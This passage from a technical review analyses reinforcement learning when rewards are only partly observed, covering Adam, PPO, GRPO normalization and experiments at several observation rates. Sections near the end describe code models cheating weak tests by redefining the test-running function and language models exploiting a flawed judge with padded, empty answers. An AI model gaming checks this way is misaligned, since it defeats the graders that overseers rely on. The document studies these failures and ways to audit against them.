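Adam does not cancel the noise. Suppose the gradient of one parameter is 1 at every update with full observation, so every step has length α. If each update instead depends on a single reward that the learner sees with probability 0.1, the divided gradient has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 10, so the average step is about α/√10, or 0.32α. The undivided gradient has a mean and mean square of 0.1, which also gives about 0.32α. Missing rewards therefore shorten the average step by the same amount whether or not the gradient is divided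 by p. Some shortening is useful, since smaller steps work better when gradients are noisier.

When rewards are seen very rarely, each one also shrinks its own step under Adam. Adam's average of squared gradients typically covers about the last thousand updates, so at p = 0.001 a single seen reward raises that average by the average's full long-run value. Romoff and colleagues suspect that a known convergence problem with Adam explains why their reward predictors learned poorly on some masked tasks.

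Many PPO programs also normalize advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Dividing rewards by p scales the advantages and their standard deviation by the same factor, so 1/p cancels, as long as the critic also learned from the divided rewards. Running reward normalization divides each reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns, which also cancels 1/p once the estimate has settled. Early in training it may not have settled. If the learner has recorded only zeros so far, the first reward it sees is divided by a number close to zero, with or without the division by p.

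If everything that depends on the reward passes through one of these parts, misjudging p does no harm, because the error only multiplies the rewards by another constant.

### Parts with a fixed size

An entropy bonus adds β times the policy's entropy H to the objective J, to discourage the agent from settling on one action too early. Without the division by p, the learner maximizes pJ + βH, which has the same best policy as J + (β/p)H. At p = 0.1, leaving out the division has the same effect as making the bonus ten times as large.

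Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, β is 0.25, and p is 0.1. The best policy under this objective picks the better action with odds of e^(1/β) to 1, or 98% of the time. Without the division, the odds fall to e^(p/β) to 1, and the agent picks the better action only 60% of the time, however long it trains.

A penalty for moving away from a reference policy works the same way. Programs that train language models often apply a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before this training. If an answer earns 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), or by e^(p/β) if the rewards are not divided by p. With β = 0.1, a model that starts at 20% correct would reach 99.98% if every reward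 were visible, but only 40% if p were 0.1 and the rewards were not divided by p.

With weaker penalties the difference disappears. Hu and colleagues used β = 0.001, at which the best policy is almost always correct in both cases. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) drop the penalty altogether in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They argue that a learned reward model is reliable only near the reference policy, so training on its scores needs the penalty, while training with a rule that checks answers does not. Forgetting to divide by p therefore does the most harm in training on human preferences, where the penalty is strong.

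Dividing by p restores the balance between the reward and the entropy bonus only if no later step cancels the factor 1/p. Normalizing advantages before adding the bonus does cancel it. The mask noise also raises the standard deviation used to normalize, so the reward counts for less against the bonus than it did with full observation, and the trainer has to lower β.

The weight on the critic's loss is harder to handle. A policy and a critic often share most of one network, which is trained on the policy's loss plus the critic's squared error times a fixed weight such as 0.5. At p = 0.1, dividing the rewards by p multiplies the policy's part by 10 but the squared error by 100. The critic's influence on the shared layers therefore rises tenfold relative to the policy's, or a hundredfold if the program normalizes the advantages. The division restores the average signals to their proportions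 under full observation, but the squared error now includes noise from the mask. Using separate networks, each with its own Adam optimizer, avoids the problem.

### How clipping brings bias back

Agents for Atari games often clip each reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that the same settings work for games with very different scores. The order of operations matters here. If the program clips first and divides afterwards, the recorded reward still averages the clipped reward, as it should. If it divides first, a seen reward r between 0 and 1 becomes r/p or 1, whichever is smaller, and the average is

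$$p \cdot \min\left(\frac{r}{p},\, 1\right) = \min(r,\, p)$$

When rewards are divided by p = 0.1 and then clipped at 1, rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 all average 0.1, so the agent can't distinguish them. This can change which policy is best. Suppose one route earns a single reward of 1 and another earns three rewards of 0.2. The first route's true total is higher (1 compared with 0.6), but after dividing and clipping, its average total is 0.1 and the second's is 0.3. Without the division, no reward is clipped, and the average totals are 0.1 and 0.06, which preserves the correct order.

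Raising the limit to C changes min(r, p) to min(r, pC). The bias disappears only when C is at least the largest reward divided by p, and a limit that high never clips. Any limit low enough to remove the spikes also lowers the average, because the rare spikes make up for the zeros.

Gradient-norm clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold. Gradients from undivided rewards are small and seldom reach the threshold, but dividing by p makes them reach it exactly when the learner has seen a large reward. Clipping then makes the policy learn too little from large rewards and leaves the gradients from small ones unchanged. The program usually clips the whole gradient at once, so a spike in the reward also weakens the entropy bonus and the critic's update in that step. Large batches reduce the problem because they average out the spikes.

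PPO's own clipping limits the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action. Whether the limit applies depends on this ratio and the sign of the advantage, so dividing by p does not directly affect the limit. The clipping also offers little protection from spikes, because the ratio is 1 at the first update on a new batch and a tenfold increase in the advantage has its full effect.

### Comparing outputs within a group

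Programs that train language models to reason often use no critic. They compare each output with other outputs for the same prompt. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, call the dominant algorithm among the trained models they examined. The model writes n outputs for a prompt, a grader gives each a reward R_i of 1 or 0, and each output receives the advantage

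$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}$$

Every token in output i gets this same advantage. If all outputs earn the same reward, all advantages are zero and the group gives no signal. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026) note in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* that when each output is correct with probability q, a group of n outputs contains both correct and incorrect ones with probability 1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ.

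If each output in a group of 8 is correct with probability ½ and every output is graded, 99% of groups contain both correct and incorrect outputs. If each output is instead graded with probability 0.1 and ungraded outputs count as zero, each output has a 5% chance of a recorded success, so 66% of groups record no successes and give no signal.

Most of the remaining groups record exactly one success. The mean is then 1/8 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the recorded success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the other seven outputs gets −0.38. (Programs that divide by n − 1 when computing the variance get 2.47 and −0.35.) On average, 3.3 of those seven are correct answers that nobody graded, and the update makes them less likely, just like the wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the update larger, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points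 out that it can enlarge the advantages by nearly a factor of 3 for groups of 8.

The average direction is still right, because only a correct output can receive the advantage of 2.65. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a formula for the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect outputs when the grader makes mistakes. The gap is (1 − δ_FN − δ_FP)/σ, where δ_FN and δ_FP are the false negative and false positive rates and σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. Like the misread sensor, the mask produces only false negatives, at a rate of 1 − p. In the example, the gap falls from 2 to 0.46. The formula assumes large groups, and a direct calculation for groups of 8 gives a larger fall, from 1.86 to 0.25, because so many groups contribute nothing to the update.

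Milder masks may do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best unit-test score was 0.892 when the grader rejected 5% of correct programs and 0.896 when it rejected half, though each figure comes from a single run.

The mask also changes which prompts count most. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), dividing by the standard deviation weights each prompt's gradient by 1/√(q(1 − q)), so a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time counts as much as one it solves 90% of the time. With unseen outputs as zero, the recorded success rate is pq, and the weight becomes

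$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{pq\,(1 - pq)}}$$

At p = 0.1, this is 1.0 for the hard prompt and 0.35 for the easy one. The mask therefore changes the objective as well as adding noise to it, so a model that cannot do well on every prompt may end up with a different trade-off between prompts than it would with full observation.

### Why the group's standard deviation cancels 1/p

Dividing by p fixes none of this. In the group with one observed success, the rescaled rewards are 10 and seven zeros. Their mean is 1.25 and their standard deviation is 3.31, so the normalized reward for the success is again (10 − 1.25)/3.31, or about 2.65.

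El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) note in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that subtracting the group mean removes any constant added to the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor. They therefore correct the divisor as well as the rewards. In a test on school mathematics problems with artificial grading errors, a small model reached 78.4% with clean rewards and 75.7% with noisy ones. Correcting only the rewards gave 75.4%, and correcting the divisor too gave 77.9%.

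The paper's results with real reward models are harder to interpret. With one model, accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with only the rewards corrected and 79.1% with both corrections. By the paper's argument, the first two methods make the same updates, so the 3.7-point difference between them must come from chance or implementation details. The full correction's gain of 2.6 points over no correction is smaller than that difference, so it could have the same causes.

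The corrected divisor would not work at p = 0.1 with groups of 8. It is the square root of an estimate of the true reward variance, which El Mansouri and colleagues calculate by subtracting the part due to grading errors from the variance of the corrected rewards. In the worked example, the true variance is 0.25, but the estimate is 1.25 for a group with one seen success and −1.07 for a group with two. Although the estimate is right on average, a program cannot divide by the square root of a negative number, and replacing the negative value with a tiny positive one would make the advantages extremely large.

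Cancelling the division by p does harm when the KL penalty is strong. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed β, GRPO settles at a lower success rate under noisy rewards than under clean ones. For a model that starts at 20% correct with β = 0.1, their formula gives a final success rate close to 100% with full observation and about 89% at p = 0.1. Dividing by p changes neither figure. In tests, they also found that PPO-style clipping stabilizes training when some rewards are wrong but does not remove the bias.

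Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the estimate from being exactly unbiased. A seen success raises both the numerator of its advantage and the divisor, and the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, because the divisor depends on the data, GRPO's gradient is an average over pairs of outputs only in the limit of large groups. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), which studies models that predict random outcomes, finds that the expected advantage is proportional to the true one without the standard deviation, but that including it adds a bias that depends on the current policy. Discarding groups that don't contain both a success and a failure adds a separate bias, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

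The simplest remedy is to leave out the standard deviation. Nguyen and colleagues describe two methods that do so. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, and RLOO subtracts the mean of the other outputs. With one seen success and rewards divided by p, Dr. GRPO gives advantages of 8.75 and −1.25, and RLOO gives 10 and −1.43. Both methods keep the factor 1/p, and the average gradient is correct apart from a constant factor of 7/8 in Dr. GRPO. Unseen correct outputs still get a negative advantage in any one group, but these errors cancel across many groups. However, the update now contains spikes and carries the full mask noise.

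Another possibility is to correct the advantages after normalizing them, or to skip the normalization. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use corrected values in the policy update in place of normalized advantages. They compare two corrections. The backward correction divides by the equivalent of p, and they warn that a small divisor inflates the variance. The forward correction avoids the division by giving a recorded success the weight 1 − p and a recorded failure the weight −p.

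For a random mask, the forward correction equals the rescaled reward minus a baseline of 1, all multiplied by p. At p = 0.1, the rescaled rewards are 10 and 0, and the forward weights are 0.9 and −0.1, which are one tenth of 10 − 1 and 0 − 1. Multiplying by p shrinks the signal and the noise equally, so any extra stability must come from the baseline or from smaller steps. Both corrections beat uncorrected GRPO in Cai and colleagues' experiments, but the corrected runs also left out group normalization, and that change may account for part of the gain.

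Hu and colleagues normalize the rewards first, then apply a weight of 1/ε to the outputs that were randomly chosen to be finished. Normalization can't cancel a weight applied after it, but the stopped outputs still enter the group's mean and standard deviation. In a replay of about 253,000 outputs, the mean reward in groups with a stopped output was 0.17 too low, and the advantages of the remaining outputs were about 14% too large. The updates differed by 37% of their size from those with every output finished. Hu and colleagues accept this bias, which did not grow during training.

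### Grading by output or by group

A trainer who can grade only a tenth of all outputs doesn't have to pick that tenth at random. The next table compares three ways to allocate 800 labels across 1,000 prompts with 8 outputs each, when each output is correct with probability ½.

| Method | Groups with a signal | Labels in each, on average | Labels spent on groups without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
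| Random outputs, unseen ones count as zero | 337 | 1.5 | 279 |
| Random outputs, unseen ones dropped | 104 | 2.3 | 559 |
| All outputs of 100 random prompts | 99 | 8 | 6 |

Dropping ungraded outputs stops the program from penalizing correct answers just because nobody graded them. But a group then gives a training signal only if it has both a graded success and a graded failure. Only 10% of groups do, so most labels go to groups that give no training signal. Grading whole groups instead gives a signal for almost the same share of prompts, 9.9%, and each of those groups has all 8 labels.

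GRPO uses the labels in a group as baselines for each other, so a label on its own gives no training signal. In the household survey, by contrast, one interview in each of many homes gave the better estimate.

Grading whole groups also solves the problem of the cancelled division. Each graded group is complete, so its mean and standard deviation are the same as with full observation. A trainer who wants to divide by p can do so on the group's finished gradient, which only changes an average over all prompts into an average over the graded ones. A trainer who chooses the prompts in advance can also skip generating the other 7,200 outputs.

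In mathematics, the label is often a reference answer, which a program can use to check any number of outputs without further labelling. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) selects a limited number of prompts, obtains the correct answer for each and scores every output for those prompts. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) also annotates a small set of prompts, but it trains on some unlabelled prompts too, using the model's own majority answer in place of a label.

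When the labels come from users who each see a single reply, the program can't grade replies by group. It has to take its baseline from somewhere else, such as a critic or the average reward over many prompts.

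## Measured performance at different observation rates

Few researchers have published scores for the same agent trained at several observation rates. The two most direct experiments, from 2018 and 2023, used simulated robots and video games. Work from 2025 and 2026 used small grid worlds and language models, mostly to study other questions. The experiments differ in whether they divide rewards by the observation rate p, how long they train and how they compute the score, and these differences can affect the scores as much as the rate does.

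### Simulated robots without division by p

In 2018, Romoff and colleagues set each reward to zero with a fixed probability and did not divide the remaining rewards by the observation rate. They had in mind a sensor that drops out or a human trainer who responds only some of the time. They used probabilities from 0.6 to 0.95, which correspond to observation rates from 0.4 to 0.05.

The four tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d are robots that must learn to move forward, and Reacher is a jointed arm that must touch a target. Each agent trained with PPO for 1 million steps. Each score is the true return averaged over the last 100 episodes and over 10 random seeds. The percentages in brackets are the masked agent's improvement over a random policy, as a share of the improvement achieved by an agent that saw every reward.

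| p | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,392 | 1,855 | 2,341 | −6.5 |
| 0.4 | 1,613 (113%) | 1,675 (90%) | 1,692 (72%) | −8.4 (95%) |
| 0.3 | 1,232 (90%) | 1,884 (102%) | 1,358 (58%) | −8.5 (95%) |
| 0.2 | 1,293 (94%) | 1,721 (93%) | 1,655 (71%) | −10.8 (88%) |
| 0.1 | 1,239 (91%) | 1,024 (55%) | 680 (29%) | −15.6 (75%) |
| 0.05 | 98 (22%) | 1,032 (55%) | 601 (26%) | −53.3 (−28%) |
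| Random policy | −272 | 17 | 1.5 | −43.1 |

Three of the four robots lost little performance at p = 0.2, when they missed four rewards in five. The exception, Walker2d, had already lost 28% at p = 0.4. HalfCheetah kept 91% of its improvement at p = 0.1 but lost most of it at p = 0.05. Reacher ended up worse than an arm that moves at random.

In this table, scores on HalfCheetah were higher at p = 0.4 than with every reward visible, and scores on Walker2d were higher at 0.2 than at 0.3. There is no obvious reason masking rewards would improve scores, so gaps this small are probably due to chance differences between runs, even with 10 seeds.

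The missing division by p probably mattered little for these robots, because Adam and the advantage normalization common in PPO programs largely cancel its effect. The drop in performance at low p should therefore come mostly from noise.

Hopper and Walker2d also earn a fixed reward of 1 for every step on which they stay upright. This constant raises the average squared reward, and therefore the mask noise, but gives no information about how to move faster. This may be one reason why both lost more performance than HalfCheetah at p = 0.1.

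### How much noise the mask added

Romoff and colleagues also measured the variance of the critic's training targets, with and without masking, for policies they had already trained. Because they did not divide the rewards by p, masking made the targets smaller and lowered their variance. Dividing the masked variance by p² gives the variance the targets would have had with rescaled rewards.

After this conversion, the variance is 8% to 26% above its full-observation value at p = 0.1, depending on the robot, and 14% to 83% above it at p = 0.05. These robots receive a reward at nearly every step, and their returns already vary a lot without the mask, so the mask adds comparatively little variance.

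The increases in target variability look too small to explain the drop in scores. At p = 0.1, Walker2d's targets were only 11% more variable, but the robot lost 71% of its improvement. One likely explanation is that most of the ordinary variance in the targets comes from differences between states, which a good baseline removes from the policy gradient. The gradient's noise ratio κ can therefore be much higher than we would expect from the variance of the targets.

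In separate runs in the same study, Romoff and colleagues tested a different kind of error by replacing 10% of the rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of rewards set to zero | 1,239 | 1,024 | 680 | −15.6 |
| 10% of rewards replaced at random | 293 | 1,580 | 720 | −21.7 |

For HalfCheetah, replacing a few rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1 hurt performance far more than leaving many rewards out. This result depends on the scale of the rewards. The study's squared errors imply that typical rewards in these runs were only about 0.05 to 0.2 in size, so the random numbers were usually much larger than the rewards they replaced. HalfCheetah had the smallest rewards of the four environments. Mask noise shrinks along with the rewards, but the random replacements stay the same size.

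### Atari games without division by p

The study's second set of experiments trained Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a simpler actor-critic method than PPO, on six Atari games. Training lasted 10 million steps, with 3 seeds. The scores are averages over all training episodes, not just the last ones.

| p | Beam Rider | Breakout | Pong | Q*bert | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
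| 1 | 2,152 | 252 | 10.0 | 4,540 | 1,381 | 630 |
| 0.7 | 1,555 (67%) | 256 (102%) | −0.5 (66%) | 2,535 (54%) | 1,196 (86%) | 563 (86%) |
| 0.5 | 919 (32%) | 223 (88%) | −6.7 (46%) | 1,666 (34%) | 938 (66%) | 496 (72%) |
| 0.25 | 492 (9%) | 102 (40%) | −20.3 (1%) | 564 (9%) | 400 (25%) | 348 (42%) |
| Random policy | 337 | 1.7 | −20.7 | 164 | 68 | 148 |

Masking hurt performance far more in the games than in the robot tasks. Game-playing agents kept on average 77% of the improvement at p = 0.7, 56% at 0.5 and 21% at 0.25, while the robots kept about 86% at both p = 0.3 and p = 0.2. In Pong, where the first player to 21 points wins, an agent that saw a quarter of its points played no better than a random one for almost the whole run.

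Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Suppose an agent's score climbs steadily from zero to its maximum over the first 2 million of 10 million steps and then stays there. Its average over the run is 90% of the maximum. If noise makes learning five times slower, the climb takes the whole run and the average falls to 50%, although the final score is the same. Any delay in learning lowers an average over training, but the robots' scores covered only the last 100 episodes.

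Batch sizes also differed. PPO on the robots made about 500 updates in 1 million steps, or roughly 2,000 steps per update. A2C made 125,000 updates in 10 million steps, or 80 steps per update. At p = 0.25, each A2C batch contained about 20 steps with a visible reward, and in most Atari games the reward is zero on most steps.

The failure to divide rewards by p is a third possible cause. The standard A2C program includes an entropy bonus with a fixed weight and does not normalize advantages. At p = 0.25, undivided rewards therefore have the same effect as making the bonus four times as large, which pushes the agent towards random play. Romoff and colleagues did not run the games with division by p, so it is unknown how much of the performance loss is due to noise.

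### Sixteen games with division by p

The 2023 experiment by Govindarajan and colleagues is the closest match to masking with rescaling. They trained PPO agents on all 16 Procgen games at p = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and divided the remaining rewards by p. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 500 levels. About every 60,000 steps, they tested it on new levels with the original, unmasked rewards, so the test measured only what the agent had learned.

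The agents saw a simplified image instead of the game's normal graphics. Each type of object in the image, such as the player, an enemy or a wall, had its own label. This separated the difficulty of seeing from the difficulty of learning from rewards, which was the purpose of the study. Agents that learn from ordinary pixels might respond differently to masking.

To summarize each game in one number, Govindarajan and colleagues first rescaled its returns so that a random agent scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. They then took the area A(p) under the curve of test scores over training, and averaged the absolute change from each rate to the next:

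$$\psi = \frac{|A(1) - A(0.75)| + |A(0.75) - A(0.5)| + |A(0.5) - A(0.25)|}{3}$$

Finally, the 16 values were rescaled so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. A high value means that changing the observation rate changed the learning curve a lot. By this measure, Bigfish, Leaper and Maze were hard, and the other 13 games were easy.

"Easy" is only relative, because the stretching discards the actual size of the effect. The final scale would run from 0 to 1 whether the unstretched values ran from 0.02 to 0.04 or from 0.02 to 0.4. A game near the bottom of the scale may still have lost a good part of its score at p = 0.25. The paper plots the learning curves but does not tabulate the areas.

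Taking absolute changes also means that ψ can be the same for a steady decline and for fluctuation. Areas of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 at the four rates give ψ = 0.1, and so do areas of 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, where the changes might only reflect differences between runs. An agent that barely learns a game even with full observation can also get a low ψ, because its area has little room to fall.

Random variation between runs could affect these results, because the study had fewer than three runs per setting on average. It involved about 450 training runs in total, and its main comparisons alone cover 192 settings (16 games, two algorithms and six combinations of image type and observation rate).

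The classification carried over to a second algorithm, Phasic Policy Gradient, whose scores correlated significantly with those of PPO. Govindarajan and colleagues also gave agents extra rewards for intermediate progress: for each new lane or river in Leaper, for exploring new places in Maze, and for collecting keys and opening doors in Heist. Performance improved in all three games and, as one would expect, the gains were larger in games that masking had affected more. These runs did not mask rewards, so they do not show whether the extra rewards would also reduce mask noise.

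Dividing by p may have had little effect in this experiment. The researchers used OpenAI's published training code for Procgen, which by default divides rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns. If they kept that setting, it cancelled the factor 1/p after an initial period, and the experiment mainly tested the effect of the noise.

### Comparing the curves with the theory

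The factor 1/p − 1, which multiplies all mask noise, rises from 0 to 4 as p falls from 1 to 0.2, then to 19 as p falls to 0.05. Scores should therefore stay nearly flat at first and drop steeply at the end, provided the noise ratio is small. With κ = 0.1, for example, a masked agent should need 1.4 times as many steps as an unmasked one at p = 0.2, 1.9 times as many at p = 0.1 and 2.9 times as many at p = 0.05. In a run of fixed length, the delay at p = 0.2 could easily go unnoticed. The robots' scores roughly follow the predicted pattern.

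The Atari averages fit a noise ratio κ near 1. At κ = 1, learning slows by a factor of 1/p. If an agent's score rises in a straight line throughout training, its average falls to p times the full-observation value, or 70%, 50% and 25% at the three rates. The measured averages were 77%, 56% and 21%. Some of this agreement must be luck, since single games ranged from 1% to 42% at p = 0.25, and few learning curves are straight lines.

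Differences in reward density could explain the order of the two sets. MuJoCo robots receive many small rewards, so the sampling noise averages out within a return, while Atari agents receive fewer, more isolated rewards. But the two sets also differ in algorithm, batch size, number of seeds and scoring, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reward density.

| | MuJoCo (2018) | Atari (2018) | Procgen (2023) |
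|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | A2C | PPO |
| Divided by p | No | No | Yes |
| Lowest p | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 10 million | 200 million |
| Score | Last 100 episodes | All training episodes | Area under test curve |

The robots can be compared more cleanly by episode length. Reacher's episodes last 50 steps and HalfCheetah's last 1,000. With equal rewards at every step, a discount factor of 0.99 and p = 0.05, the standard deviation of the mask noise at the start of an episode is 62% of the return for 50 steps and 31% for 1,000. Consistent with this, Reacher had the largest loss at p = 0.05. At p = 0.1, however, it did better than Hopper and Walker2d, whose episodes can be much longer.

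The Procgen results fit a simple rule about sparse rewards less well. Leaper and Maze give their only reward at the end, which is the noisiest arrangement for a given return, and both games were sensitive to p. Heist, Coinrun, Jumper and Ninja also give a reward only at the end, but they counted as easy. Bigfish, which rewards the player for every smaller fish it eats, counted as hard.

Two features of the experiment could help explain this, though neither explanation has been tested. First, the standard Procgen settings collect tens of thousands of steps for each update, so each batch can contain many complete episodes, and much of the mask noise averages out before it affects the policy. Second, the area under a learning curve changes most in games where agents are still improving for much of the run. Bigfish may be such a game, because a player must survive a long time to eat many fish.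 Its late rewards also affect the scores of many earlier actions.

### Rewards seen one time in twenty

In 2025, Kazemipour and colleagues tested an agent that observes 5% of its rewards and does not rescale them. Their grid world, Bottleneck, has a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1 and a snake worth −10. Some other cells also give a reward of −10, but the agent can never observe it. A button switches the monitor on and off. While the monitor is on, the agent loses 0.2 per step and observes its reward either every time or, in the harder version, with probability 0.05.

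The agent averages the rewards it has seen, assumes the worst about the others, and adds a bonus for states and actions it knows little about. It also sets aside some episodes just to look for unseen rewards.

Across 30 seeds, this agent found the best guaranteed policy in both versions, but it needed many more steps in the 5% version, which matches the direction of the 1/ρ bound. When the agent knew in advance how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps on average in the 5% version.

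Without the episodes set aside for observing rewards, the agent still solved the task when every reward was visible with the monitor on, but it failed when only 5% were. At that rate, a single visit to a cell leaves the reward unseen 95% of the time, and an agent that assumes the worst after one visit never returns. The failure comes from giving up too early on rewards the agent would eventually have seen, not from variance.

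Kazemipour and colleagues compared the new method with an older algorithm, which failed in both versions because it started with random guesses about the hidden penalties and could not correct them. The older algorithm could learn if its initial guesses were pessimistic, but it was still slower than the new method, and lower observation rates appeared to slow it more.

Each reward in this grid always has the same value, so seeing it once is enough to learn it, as with the fixed-payment bandit arms. When 5% of rewards are seen, 59 visits give a 95% chance of seeing a given reward at least once. With rescaled rewards, it takes about 7,300 visits for the average to have the same chance of being within 0.1 of a reward of 1, so a learner that uses them might not match the success reported here at 5%.

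Steps with unseen rewards can also be useful because they show how actions change the state. *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* (2025) measured this benefit with recorded data in which some trajectories had all their rewards and the rest had none, as under episode-level masking. The data sets contained 1,000 or 1,500 trajectories of 8 steps each, and the researchers repeated every simulation 100 times.

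The same learning method received either all the trajectories or only those with rewards. Both versions used the same rewards, but the first also learned about transitions from the trajectories without rewards. It found better policies, and its advantage was largest when few trajectories had rewards. REINFORCE has no model of transitions, so it cannot use the trajectories without rewards in this way.

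### Language models with unreliable or occasional grading

Few experiments have directly tested low observation rates in language-model training. The 2025 experiments by Cai and colleagues are close to such a test, but their artificial grader accepted 10% of wrong answers to mathematics problems as well as rejecting 20% of correct ones. Without the false acceptances, the grader would be a random mask at p = 0.8.

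The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models with five random seeds and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. Both of their corrections came close to training on clean grades, measured by whether at least one of eight answers was correct. At p = 0.8, however, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so the result is little evidence of how the corrections would perform at p = 0.1, where that factor is 36 times as large.

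A trainer might combine a weak check that always runs with a strong one that takes too many resources to run every time. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies this arrangement for models that learn to write programs. Such a model may cheat by passing the weak tests without solving the task, for example by defining its own version of the function that runs the tests. The strong check would catch the cheat, but it runs on only some of the programs.

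One default design in the paper randomly audits programs that pass the weak check and corrects for the probability of an audit, so the reward is right on average. Suppose a pass is worth 1, a failure 0 and the audit rate is 0.1. An audited cheat must then receive 1 − 1/0.1 = −9, because the nine in ten cheats that are not audited receive 1. This is equivalent to subtracting the weak check's reward before masking, so honest programs get exactly 1 whether or not they are audited, and the mask adds noise only to the rewards of cheats.

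Group normalization can make a partial audit reinforce cheating. If all eight programs in a group are cheats and the trainer audits one, the audited one gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each, so the update makes those seven more likely. Even a complete audit may not discourage cheating. If every passing program in a group is a cheat, correcting their rewards to 0 makes all the rewards in the group equal, and the group gives no training signal.

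*Audit Where Hacks Pay* therefore proposes a reward of −1 for a caught cheat in this example, which exactly reverses the advantages in such a group. The paper compares several ways of choosing programs to audit, using three seeds for each. Under its own method, the audit budget was a fraction of the programs that passed the weak check, so the number of audits fell during training as fewer programs cheated.

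### Hiding parts of a reward on purpose

Trainers can also use random masking to make a reward harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions. A judge model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question. Rubrics averaged nearly 30 criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the answer met.

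The training judge made mistakes, and the models learned to exploit them. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge graded the models' answers to separate test questions. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. Late in training, many answers consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists that looked well organized but had little content.

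Yang and colleagues then removed a random part of each rubric at every training step and computed the reward from the remaining criteria. The table gives the stronger judge's average score for the 8-billion-parameter model over steps 400 to 600 (400 to 540 in the last row).

| Criteria kept | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| 80% | 28.7 | |
| 70% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| 60% | 28.5 | |
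| 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| 40% | 27.7 | |

Models trained with and without dropout reached similar best scores during training, but those trained with dropout declined less after their peak. This benefit remained when the researchers extended training to two passes through the data.

Unlike hiding whole rewards, this method gives every answer a reward at every step and grades all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so comparisons within the group stay fair. It also saves no labels, because the judge grades the full rubric in a single call and the program discards part of the result.

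The mask also removes less information than its rate suggests, because criteria often overlap. On a small sample of science questions, dropping about half of the criteria removed 20% of the variance in reward between answers. By the same measure, hiding half of all rewards removes 67% if each reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Mask noise also falls on different answers in the two cases. Let w_k be the weight of criterion k, let δ_k be the difference between an answer's verdict on it and the group's average verdict, and let p be the chance of keeping a criterion. Dividing the variance that Yang and colleagues derive by p² gives

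$$\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

This has the same form as the mask noise of a return, with criteria in place of steps. Suppose one answer is ahead of its group by a single criterion of weight 10, and another is ahead by ten criteria of weight 1. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is 10 for the first answer and 3.2 for the second. An answer that uses a trick to satisfy one heavy criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than an answer that is better in many ways. Hiding whole rewards instead gives both answers the same noise, because the noise then depends only on the total.

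The researchers offer this argument as intuition, not as an established mechanism. They point out that the variance before division is largest when half the criteria are dropped, which was also the best setting for medical questions, but they do not rely on the match. Group normalization removes the factor p from the signal, and the noise keeps growing relative to the signal as more criteria are dropped. The poor result with 40% of criteria kept may simply be because the remaining criteria no longer cover everything that makes an answer good, as the researchers also suggest.

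Nearly all of these results come from single training runs. The exception is a 4-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues trained twice on medical questions with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The larger model's gains of 1 to 2 points on medical questions are smaller than this 3.1-point difference between identical runs, so they could be due to chance. The gain of 7 points on science questions is more than twice the difference.

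## Ways to lose less

Rescaling uses only the observed reward and the observation rate p. A learner usually has more information, such as the number of rewards observed so far, earlier rewards for the same action, and perhaps a trained model's predictions. Several methods use this information to reduce mask noise. Those that assume the least come first.

### Averaging only the seen rewards

Suppose the agent takes one action in one state n times, and the reward has mean μ and variance σ². The learner can average all n rescaled rewards, with unseen ones as zero, or it can average only the rewards it saw. The two averages have variances of

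$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{p} + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\mu^2\right] \qquad \text{and about} \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{np}$$

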